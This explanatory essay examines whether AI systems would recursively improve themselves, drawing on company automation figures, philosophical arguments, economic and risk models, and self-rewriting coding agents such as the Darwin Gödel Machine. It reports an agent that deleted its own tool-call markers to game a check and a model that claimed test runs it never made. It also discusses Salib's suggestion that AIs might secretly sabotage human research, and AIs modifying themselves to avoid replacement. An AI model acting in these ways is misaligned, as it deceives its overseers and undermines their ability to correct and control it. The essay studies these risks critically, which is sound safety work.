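Developers are already using AI to build AI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions, a task that OpenAI's staff still do themselves.

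By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. Before June, the ratio was below one. But over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

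The same month, Anthropic published a different measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that rated more than sixty tasks in AI development from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at level 3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement.

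On that scale, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. "Leads" can suggest more independence than the definition allows. Anthropic's agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to company figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

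Both companies were measuring themselves. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and calls its methods preliminary. Anthropic drew its ratings from internal documents and messages. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, since hours of agent work are a poor measure of who leads a task.

METR provided a partial check in November, after eleven weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive.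 METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement.

These findings support the claim that a developer who gains from one round of self-modification will want another. Whether the gains from one round can help produce further gains depends instead on obstacles in the research itself.

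### Many attempts or a few long programmes

The same evidence gives very different values of n, the number of attempts, depending on what counts as one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. Anthropic has no work at level 5, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities. By that definition, neither company has reported an attempt, so there is no record of harmless attempts to learn from.

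A looser definition of self-modification counts every new model that a developer builds with substantial help from an earlier one. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Three in four months is about nine a year. If each had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, one company would have about a 60% chance of at least one success in ten years at that rate.

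The 60% figure depends on treating each model as a fresh start, but Anthropic carries over its staff, its computers and most of its methods between models. One model also helps to build the next before anyone has finished assessing the earlier one. The work looks more like one continuous programme than nine separate attempts a year.

A 5% chance of success per year is the same as about 0.5% for each of ten models built that year, so dividing the programme differently doesn't change the total risk. The total does depend on how correlated the outcomes are. Suppose six companies each build ten models, and each model has a 1% chance of success. If all sixty outcomes are independent, the cumulative probability of at least one success is 45%. If the models within each company succeed or fail together, because the company's safety methods either work or don't, there are in effect only six attempts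 and the probability is 6%.

The true figure probably lies between them. A company's methods and habits persist from one model to the next, which makes the outcomes similar. But each new model is more capable and may work with less supervision, so its behaviour can't be predicted reliably from earlier failures. For now, it makes more sense to estimate a yearly risk for each of a handful of programmes, and revise it as the models and safeguards change, than to count hundreds of independent attempts.

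On that reading, n is smaller than it might seem from the 2011 commenter's picture of one system after another, but the series is harder to end. In a continuous programme, work on the next model is already under way, so nobody has to decide to let another system try.

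## Whether an AI system would choose to modify itself

An AI system that could modify itself without being told to by its developers would still need a reason to try. The forum participant who gave the 35% estimate assumed that every system would have such a reason, and counted each one as a self-modifier unless its developers forbade it. But capable systems might show *disinclination*, their own unwillingness to modify themselves or build more capable successors. If all of them did, none would attempt either unasked, however many had the chance.

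### Why more ability helps with almost any goal

The usual argument that an AI system would try to modify itself is that becoming more capable would help it achieve its goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it plays better in every later game, and few other actions would help it for so long. The argument doesn't assume that the system has feelings, because Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

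Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, resources and greater cognitive ability. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would interfere with many other things they want.

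One critic of Bostrom's list considered an agent with randomly selected desires and concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose to enhance its own cognition. A reader objected that enhancement is meant to put the agent in a better position later, and that the critic's models included no action that does this. The dispute matters less for systems that companies train to do useful work, because their goals are not random and skill helps with most such work.

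An AI system may still have stronger reasons not to modify itself. Omohundro warned that many changes would be bad for the system making them. If a change subtly altered the system's goal, it would act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

A simple formula shows how much risk a system should accept. Suppose it has a chance *a* of achieving its goal if it stays as it is, and a chance *b* if it modifies itself and the goal survives. Suppose also that with probability *q* the goal doesn't survive, in which case the system has no chance of achieving the original one. Modification then helps only if (1 − q) × b is greater than a, which means that

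q < 1 − a/b.

A system that could raise its chance of achieving its goal from 10% to 50% by modifying itself should accept up to an 80% risk of losing that goal in the process. If the modification would only raise its chance from 90% to 95%, it should accept a risk of only about 5%.

### Ten paperclips a day

Kruel doubted that a system with a modest goal would go to such lengths. In an exchange on LessWrong, he asked why designers who could tell an AI what a paperclip is couldn't also tell it to make just ten. Another participant replied that the hard part was getting every detail of the instruction right and having the system keep to it while modifying itself, not specifying the number. The participant thought an AI told to make ten paperclips a day "as efficiently as possible" would quite probably wipe out humanity. Someone else asked how anyone was measuring efficiency, since a machine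 that used a few hundred kilojoules a day was unlikely to destroy anything.

Kruel argued that a system can judge whether a change is an improvement only if it has an exact specification of its output. He found it implausible that a system could follow such a specification yet ignore limits on space, time and resources, and he saw no incentive for it to do anything it hadn't been told to do. But a measure of improvement doesn't include a stopping point, even when the measure is exact, as it is for a program whose task is to raise a test score.

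The other participant's reply depended on the words "per day". A system that must make ten paperclips every day has to protect its supplies from financial and political disruption, the collapse of civilization and eventually the death of the sun. Under the formula, if a system already has a 99% chance of making ten paperclips once, no modification is worth more than a 1% risk to that goal. But if it must make ten every day without end, its chance of success without modification is close to zero, so almost any change that might help is worth the risk.

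A goal with an end point may not be enough either. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) recounts Bostrom's argument that an AI ordered to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, and might spend ever more resources on checking. One participant in the LessWrong exchange proposed fixing this by allowing the machine 10 kilojoules for the whole job and telling it not to worry too much about failing. A system that needs only a 95% chance of success has no reason to modify itself once it reaches that level.

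Kruel's doubt is therefore reasonable for goals with an endpoint, a budget and some tolerance of failure, but it doesn't apply when a developer asks for the best possible result, as a company in close competition probably will.

### Gans's paperclip maker

Even a system with an ambitious goal might refuse to improve itself, because a more capable successor could endanger that goal. People who build an AI that could overpower them face a *control problem*, and so does an AI that builds a stronger AI. Gans examined this problem with an economic model.

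In his model, agents take resources by force, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength and no resources but can spend what it acquires on becoming stronger. If every gain in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps strengthening itself until it is as strong as the strongest human and takes everything.

Gans then added two assumptions:

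1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, the takeover doesn't happen. A power-gathering AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI, have a different goal and take all its resources. The paperclip AI could then make no paperclips, so it leaves the power-gathering AI switched off and makes the paperclips it can. It does switch on research AIs, which find better ways to make paperclips but can't seize anything. A research AI won't switch on a power-gathering AI either, because it would face the same danger. The paperclip AI can then get resources only by voluntary trade, so its existence leaves people no worse off.

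The model implies a lower chance that an attempt at self-improvement ends with the system beyond human control. It doesn't imply fewer attempts, because the paperclip AI still improves itself through research.

That conclusion requires that an AI can do research without gaining power, which seems unlikely. An AI that studies chemistry or computer networks to make more paperclips may also learn how to make explosives or break into computers. Gans also treats the power-gathering AI's betrayal as certain (q = 100%). If it were less than certain, a large enough gain could justify the risk. A paperclip AI that expected ten times as many paperclips from a loyal helper should switch it on unless the chance of betrayal exceeded 90%.

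Gans considered whether the paperclip AI could give its helper the goal of handing resources back. He thought this would fail because the helper could never be sure it had gathered enough power. It would keep gathering more, using resources its maker wanted for paperclips, and would avoid switching itself off in case its maker still needed it.

A more important question is whether a single AI could become more powerful by changing itself and still commit its later self to its original goals. If it could, it would have no separate helper to fear, and the takeover scenario would return. Gans wrote that he could not determine in his paper whether this is possible.

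### Salib's two systems

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions, which he considers too contestable. He argues that capable systems would have reason to fear improved ones, would probably recognize the danger before they could improve themselves, and could work together to resist improvement. He notes that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, since a system need only act as if it were afraid.

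In Salib's example, a paperclip-making system called AI1 considers building a more capable one, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 the goal of collecting steel, AI2 may dismantle the hardware that AI1 runs on. AI1 could instead copy its own objective into AI2, but if that objective counts only the paperclips a system makes itself, AI2 would be a stronger competitor.

AI1 might therefore tie both systems to a single shared score, or retrain itself so that it becomes AI2. Salib thinks even these measures could fail because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns in training to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal. If AI1 earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips, it may have come to value the bending itself. AI2 might find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The shared score would rise, but AI2 would be using metal for something AI1 doesn't value.

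Goal misgeneralization occurs in real systems. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each chest required a key, and the AI earned rewards only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

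Salib also considers changes that involve no retraining. Exact copies of AI1 would share its goals, but if the goal is "maximize the metal that AI1 bends", each copy would be a rival. Faster hardware would be safer for AI1, but getting it might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

He doesn't consider changes to scaffolding. A system could write itself better tools, instructions or memory without changing its weights, and it would probably keep most of the goals it acquired in training. A system could also keep its goals while changing its code if its designers had stored the two separately. For example, a chess program with a new search procedure still counts checkmate as a win. Current neural networks don't allow this, because their goals aren't stored in a separate part of their billions of parameters.

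A successor also doesn't have to threaten the original. If AI1's goal is that paperclips exist, whoever makes them, then an AI2 with exactly that goal is an ally. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so preserving a goal may matter more to it than preserving any particular copy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that the weaker of two AIs with the same goals might destroy itself to let the stronger one take over. Salib accepts that a system might gladly give way to a successor that shared its priorities. His argument is therefore strong for retraining, where nobody can guarantee the resulting goals, but much weaker for improvements to scaffolding.

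### Which ability arrives first

A system will refuse to improve itself only if it can recognize the danger but can't remove it. Salib therefore asks in what order AI systems will gain the abilities to improve themselves, recognize the danger, and align a successor. Aligning a successor here means giving it the original system's goals, which may be bad for people.

| Order of arrival | What the system does | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
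|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

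Salib expects systems to see the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later solve alignment. To see the risk, a system must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than one with the right ones. Human abilities give this order some support, since most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

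He predicted that progress would therefore level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". This would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If the ranking is wrong and alignment comes before self-improvement, he thinks that would also be good news, since a problem that is easy for AI systems should also be easy for people.

The ranking is plausible for a system that plans its own improvement. It doesn't cover narrow programs that have no model of their own goals but that developers could use to improve AI. Salib excludes this case from his definition of self-improvement but considers it a serious danger.

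A larger problem is that Salib expects systems to wait until they solve alignment, but the formula requires only that the risk be low enough for the expected gain. A system that could raise its chance of success from 10% to 50% should go ahead even with a 70% chance of losing its goal, though it would be far from solving alignment. Salib says human developers keep building AI despite the danger partly because of arms races, but many of them expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, and an AI system could reach the same conclusion about its successor.

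### Refusing together

Competition could push AI systems to improve themselves even if each would prefer to wait. Salib thinks they could cooperate better than people do, because they might reveal their code to one another, exact copies might be able to predict each other's choices, and there would be only a few capable systems at first. People would keep building more of them, so he suggests that the systems might also obstruct human research by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results.

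This is in some tension with the rest of Salib's argument. To trust one another's code, the systems would have to understand the plans or dispositions in it, which he concedes may be hard. If they learned to do that well, they could probably also inspect a successor's goals, and would then have much less reason to refuse to build one.

The sabotage is also a poor safeguard for people, because a system that secretly ruins its developers' research is already acting against them. If they couldn't stop it, they would have lost control without any self-improvement.

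### What refusing would cost the system

A system that refuses to modify itself also takes risks. Salib notes that when people develop better models, they are likely to stop running the old ones. He treats this as a reason for AI systems to hold back human research, but it is also a reason for a system to improve itself before its developers replace it.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of achieving its goal as it is, and an 80% chance after a modification that preserves the goal. It should accept up to a 25% risk that the modification changes its goal. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that its developers will replace it before it finishes. If the modification would prevent replacement, the system's chance of success is 30% without the modification and still 80% with it, so it should accept a risk of up to about 63%. If the developers are just as likely to replace the modified system,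 both chances halve and the limit stays at 25%. The threat of replacement therefore encourages self-modification only when the modification helps the system avoid being replaced.

Staying the same may not protect the system's goal either. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argued that a better understanding of the world can make an old goal meaningless. He imagined an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about people to conclude that there are no souls. He also compared the goals programmers choose for an AI to the goals of human genes. People now defeat their genes' goals with contraceptives because they don't share those goals.

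If Tegmark is right, a system that refuses to rewrite itself but continues to learn could lose its goal anyway. It should therefore compare the risk of modifying itself with the risk of ordinary learning, which makes modification look less risky than it does in Salib's argument.

Systems might sometimes change their goals on purpose. Bostrom's example is an agent that can't get good deals because nobody trusts it. If it visibly adopts the goal of keeping its promises, others will have more reason to deal with it. Omohundro gives a similar example, credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent deters attacks by adopting the goal of retaliating even when this harms the agent itself. So when several systems compete or bargain, they have a strong tendency to preserve their goals, but there are exceptions.

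### Evidence from existing models

Salib's evidence in 2024 was indirect. The AI that collected useless keys had learned an unintended goal, but it had no opportunity to modify itself. He also reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could readily explain why a more capable AI might endanger a less capable one. A model can repeat such an argument without acting on it, just as people can explain the dangers of smoking and still smoke.

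OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. This more recent evidence is hard to reconcile with current models being strongly disinclined to do such work. But people asked them to do it, so their cooperation is only weak evidence of whether they would start unasked. It also doesn't refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, which was about systems that could act on their own preferences.

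None of this evidence tests willingness directly. A direct test would give a model a working way to change itself, tell it what the change would do, and let it decide. Researchers could offer some models a change that preserves their goals and others an equally useful change that puts those goals at risk. It would support Salib if the models accepted the safe change much more often, and count against him if they accepted both equally often. If they did nothing in either case, they might be disinclined to modify themselves, or they might not act without an instruction, as Kruel expected.

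An experiment in which a model resists retraining by its developers could show that the model protects its goals from other people's changes, but not that it would refuse to modify itself. The same model might rewrite itself if it had a way to keep those goals.

### Whether one willing system is enough

Chalmers took disinclination seriously as a barrier to an intelligence explosion. He used *defeater* for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as wars and shortages of resources. Others are motivational, including disinclination and deliberate prevention. He considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters.

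Chalmers suggested that systems might be disinclined to create successors because people design them that way, or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors aren't in their interests. Omohundro doubted that the design approach would work. If designers gave a system an aversion to changing its own source code, it might build another program to do the computations it couldn't do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that. But these workarounds evade only an aversion to editing one's own code. A system with an aversion to the existence of any more capable successor would gain nothing by having another program build one. The difficulty for designers would be specifying that aversion correctly and making it last.

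Most AI systems being unwilling to modify themselves might not prevent repeated self-modification, since a single exception could start the process. If each system independently has a 2% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one of 100 is willing is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This is only the chance that some system tries. If 5% of willing systems end up beyond human control, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 10%.

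Chalmers considered a version of this reply and accepted that it might be correct if the willing system is the first one more intelligent than any human. Otherwise, earlier systems might keep it under control. The chance that the first system is willing is only 2%, but if effective control requires ten systems to exist already, the chance that at least one of those ten is willing is 18%.

The 87% also depends on the systems choosing independently, and Salib's argument gives a reason to doubt that they would. If every capable system can see that a successor would endanger its goals, they will all refuse for the same reason. The 2% might then be the chance that this shared reason is mistaken, in which case the chance of finding a willing system is 2% whether there are 100 systems or 10,000.

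An intermediate case may be more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a shared reason makes all capable systems refuse. Otherwise, they choose independently, and each has a 20% chance of being willing. Any one system still has a 2% chance of being willing overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 systems is willing is 10%, and adding more systems would barely increase it.

It would be surprising, though, if every capable system refused to modify itself. Salib relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This explains why a system can't count on its successor to share its goals, but it also allows for a highly intelligent system whose goal is to create the most capable successor possible, or one that cares only about finishing today's task and not about what its successor does tomorrow. Neither has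 Salib's reason to refuse, because his argument applies only to systems with goals for the future that a successor might abandon.

How many AI systems are willing to modify themselves will depend partly on their developers. A company that wants help with its next model has reason to keep the models that help readily and retrain those that hesitate. Even if only 2% of capable systems would be willing without this selection and retraining, the share among the systems companies use could be much higher.

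## Repeated rewriting within one system

The main argument is about a series of attempts by different systems. A single attempt can also involve several rewrites, because one would rarely be enough to put a system beyond human control. Each rewrite could break something. Researchers have built systems that rewrite themselves dozens of times, so there are experiments on this part of the argument.

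Most of these systems take their name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. This also protects its goal, because, as *Goedel Machines* explains, the program can change its goal only after proving that the change is useful by the standards of its current goal.

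### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Nobody can supply such proofs for real software. A new search tool, for example, may help one language model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives it tools. The first version had only two, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. From there the system repeats a loop:

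1. It picks a parent from an archive of all earlier versions that still work.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new version tries 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the best versions get another 140.
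5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The choice of parent is partly random. A version's weight rises steeply with its score and falls with each working child it already has. A version that solves 50% of its tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%, but loses that lead by the time it has ten working children.

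After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or having it solve a task several times and ask a model to choose the best answer.

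The controls help show where the gains came from. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the runs.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no rewriting | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

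In the third row, the editor never improves, so there is no recursion. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Recursion therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and perhaps less, because the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version without recursion cost about $10,000. The archive made a larger difference. Without it, 80 rounds of self-modification gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other.

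Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with other language models. The SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. The Polyglot agent scored only slightly higher than the starting agent with the same model (36.8% against 35.6%). Much of what the system learned on Polyglot seems to have been specific to the model it originally ran on.

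In one experiment, a version of the system gamed its test. The underlying model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text, and in one case it reported six passing tests that it had never run. The researchers tasked the system with reducing this behavior. The agent's code wrote a special marker whenever a tool really ran, and a hidden function checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a call. In 150 rounds, one version legitimately reached 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two rewrites by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the function could no longer detect any tool calls the model invented. Such gaming was more common when the agents could see the checking functions.

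### Later systems

The main successors differ in how they choose what to rewrite. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* favours versions whose descendants do well, since rewriting a mediocre program can eventually produce an excellent one. Its best agent matched the best officially checked human-built agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives its agent more evidence for each edit. The agent can compare two of its own runs, or compare its run with another branch's run on the same task, instead of studying one failure. Using an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks after 24 rewrites, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same budget. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%.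 That lead is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed few repeat runs.

The paper also tests the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to see whether they had improved at anything else. Its own agent's score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, but the Huxley-Gödel agent's score fell to 13.3%. So a series of rewrites that each looked acceptable on one test left the Huxley-Gödel agent slightly worse on another.

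*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several published scores, including a rise from 17% to 53% for an earlier system called SICA. Compared with one another, these scores don't reliably show progress in self-modification, because the systems used different models and different selections of tasks, and a better model can raise the score without any better self-modification.

Whether a system can get better at improving itself matters more to the main argument. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that proposes improvements, and the agents couldn't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. Their system's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The system also improved outside programming, where its score at predicting which research papers a conference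 would accept rose from 0 to 71%, though the zero reflected answers in the wrong format rather than a complete lack of ability.

The researchers then moved the evolved improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Given 50 rounds to produce a better grader, the evolved procedures raised the score from 0 to 63%, while the original procedure made no progress. This is good evidence that the system had learned something general about making improvements. But when the researchers let both keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved procedures reached 64% and the original 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. The better procedure saved time without clearly raising the final score, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to show improvement that speeds itself up.

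### What stays fixed

Nearly all of this rewriting changes scaffolding. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that change, the agents' code and the archive, from those that stay outside the loop, which include the language models and the test feedback. The hyperagents could edit more, but their model, tasks and scoring were also fixed, as was the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools, also scaffolding, while working on a task. Some systems do change a model's weights, and *Harness^2* (2026) gives self-rewarding language models as an example.

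People also started each of these loops by writing the first agent, choosing the benchmark and deciding how many rounds to pay for. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits, and the Mendel Gödel Machine had no network access. Nobody lost control of any of these systems, so all of them count as failed attempts. They are useful as evidence of how often rewriting breaks a system and how well a test catches the damage.

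### The second cumulative-probability argument

The formula for the chance that every attempt fails also gives the chance that a system survives every rewrite, so each additional rewrite makes survival less likely. If each rewrite independently has a 1% chance of an error that is fatal or changes the system's goals, a system has about a 37% chance of avoiding such an error over 100 rewrites and about a 1 in 23,000 chance over 1,000. At that rate, a system that needs thousands of rewrites to escape human control would almost never complete them with its abilities and goals intact.

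The error rate in the Darwin Gödel Machine was far above 1%. Only 41 of the 80 new versions (51.3%) in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. At that rate, if the system couldn't go back to an earlier version, it would have had about a 0.1% chance of making ten working rewrites in a row.

Yudkowsky made a version of this argument on LessWrong, with a billion rewrites instead of a hundred. He wrote that any independent chance of a rewrite warping the system's goals would add up to near certainty over that many rewrites. He thought designers could avoid this because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment, where a program might check its changes as strictly as a mathematician checks a proof. The billionth theorem proved from sound axioms is as reliable as the first, and any fault in the axioms would be there from the start. He concluded that a design without some such protection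 is doomed.

"Any" is too strong when the number of rewrites is fixed. Another participant worried about a system that accepts a one-in-ten-billion chance of changed goals at each rewrite. The cumulative chance is only about 10% after a billion rewrites and reaches 50% after about seven billion.

A critic in the discussion rejected the argument for a different reason. He said the fourth or tenth generation of the system might solve a problem its designers had left unsolved, so nobody can assume that a bug will persist undetected through a billion rewrites. Someone replied that the bug might be in the part that decides what to rewrite. There is no particular reason to expect a system that misidentifies bugs to find that one, and it may add more. The critic answered that he was only denying that failure was nearly certain, not predicting success. A half-finished system might still succeed by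 repairing itself as it learned more about its purpose.

Another participant then drew a distinction that seems to me the most important in the exchange.

Random errors might well correct themselves if the target is broad, such as being a competent agent of some kind, because incompetent versions drop out. No similar process returns a system to one specific goal. The system may learn what its designers intended, but it could know this without caring about it.

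The benchmarks measure whether an agent can program, so they remove versions that can't, but they would not remove a version that programs well and has acquired an unwanted aim.

A further objection was that the errors can't be independent, because a design either has a flaw that spoils some share of its rewrites or doesn't. Suppose half of all designs have a flaw that ruins 2% of rewrites and the rest have none. The average risk on the first rewrite is still 1%, but 57% of systems survive 100 rewrites, compared with 37% if errors were independent, and half survive forever. Ten clean rewrites lower the chance that a design is flawed only from 50% to 45%.

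### Backups, tests and a faulty checker

With a backup, an otherwise fatal error wastes only one round of rewriting, provided something detects the error and restores the old version. Suppose a test catches 95% of the bad rewrites in the 1% example. The chance that a rewrite does lasting damage falls to 0.05%, and 95% of systems survive 100 rewrites. But fewer than 1% survive 10,000, so testing with a constant miss rate only delays the problem.

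A second, independent test that also catches 95% of errors would raise the probability of survival over 10,000 rewrites to 78%. If both tests miss the same errors, the second does not raise that probability.

The hyperagents developed some of this machinery themselves. One added code to record scores across versions and a memory for notes on what had worked. According to a note from the paper-review task, accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52% after a change made the agent accept 94% of papers. The next rewrite tightened the criteria for rejection. This worked because the scores came from outside the code the agent could edit.

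The system is less likely to survive if rewrites can damage the checker. Suppose each rewrite also has a 0.1% chance of disabling the 95% test, after which every bad rewrite gets through. The chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites falls from 61% to 25%, even though disabling the test does no harm by itself. The version that deleted its tool markers is a small real example, because part of the checking apparatus was in code that the agent could reach.

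Developers check rewrites in different ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer evolves along with the coding agent, but the system still runs the full Polyglot evaluation afterwards. *Harness^2* relies least on a fixed test, since it improves its scaffolding during use without correct answers to compare against. That is closer to a system rewriting itself in the world, where errors would be harder to catch.

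The chance that a system rewriting itself indefinitely will ever suffer a serious error depends on how fast the error rate per rewrite falls. If the rate starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, about 98% of systems never suffer a serious error. If it falls more slowly, from 1% to a half of 1%, then a third of 1%, and so on, every system eventually suffers one, but 81% still haven't after a billion rewrites.

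No one knows whether real error rates would fall like this. A more capable system should be better at checking its work, but it may also attempt larger changes, and each version is harder for the previous one to understand. The experiments are too short to settle the question, because they ran for at most a few hundred rounds, spread over many branches.

### The supermartingale proposal

In a related discussion, one participant suggested a way to limit the total risk without proofs. A *supermartingale* is a quantity that changes by chance but whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. A gambler's money in a casino is an example. Suppose developers could give a self-modifying system a danger score from 0 to 1, where 1 means permanent failure, and allow only rewrites that don't raise the expected score. Then:

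1. After any number of rewrites, the expected score is at most the starting score, d.
2. The score is 1 whenever the system has failed and never below 0 otherwise, so the expected score is at least the chance that the system has failed.
3. The chance of failure is therefore at most d, however many rewrites there are.

The rule permits risks but requires the score to fall after each one that goes well. With a score of 10%, a rewrite that has a 1% chance of permanent failure is acceptable only if success lowers the score to about 9.1%. On these terms, the system could take a 1% risk at most ten times. The compounding argument assumes a constant error rate, which the rule would forbid, so the proposal doesn't contradict it. The halving series obeys the rule, with a starting score of about 2%.

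A participant who worked through the mathematics thought it mostly restated the wish for a positive chance of never failing. The proposer partly agreed, but found the restatement useful because it suggests a policy of taking a risk only when it should yield information that lowers later risks. Someone else asked where the first guarantees would come from, since a test result may mean nothing once the system is in a new situation. The proposer answered that some statistical tests do not assume that future cases resemble past ones.

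That answer is correct, but choosing the score is a harder problem. Developers can measure whether a rewritten agent still edits code, but they have no comparable measure of how close its goals are to going wrong. If the system can influence the score, a bound on the score does not limit the actual danger.

### Harmless failures and altered goals

How compounding errors affect the main argument depends on what the errors do. If they all disable the system, they lower p. An attempt that needs 100 rewrites, each with a 1% chance of a disabling error, is 37% as likely to succeed as it would be without errors, so reaching the same cumulative risk takes 2.7 times as many attempts. If each attempt needs 1,000 rewrites, it takes about 23,000 times as many, so the cumulative risk could be negligible.

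Errors that change goals and leave the abilities alone work differently. Suppose half of the 1% is of each kind. The results after 100 rewrites, counting any that the system undoes, are:

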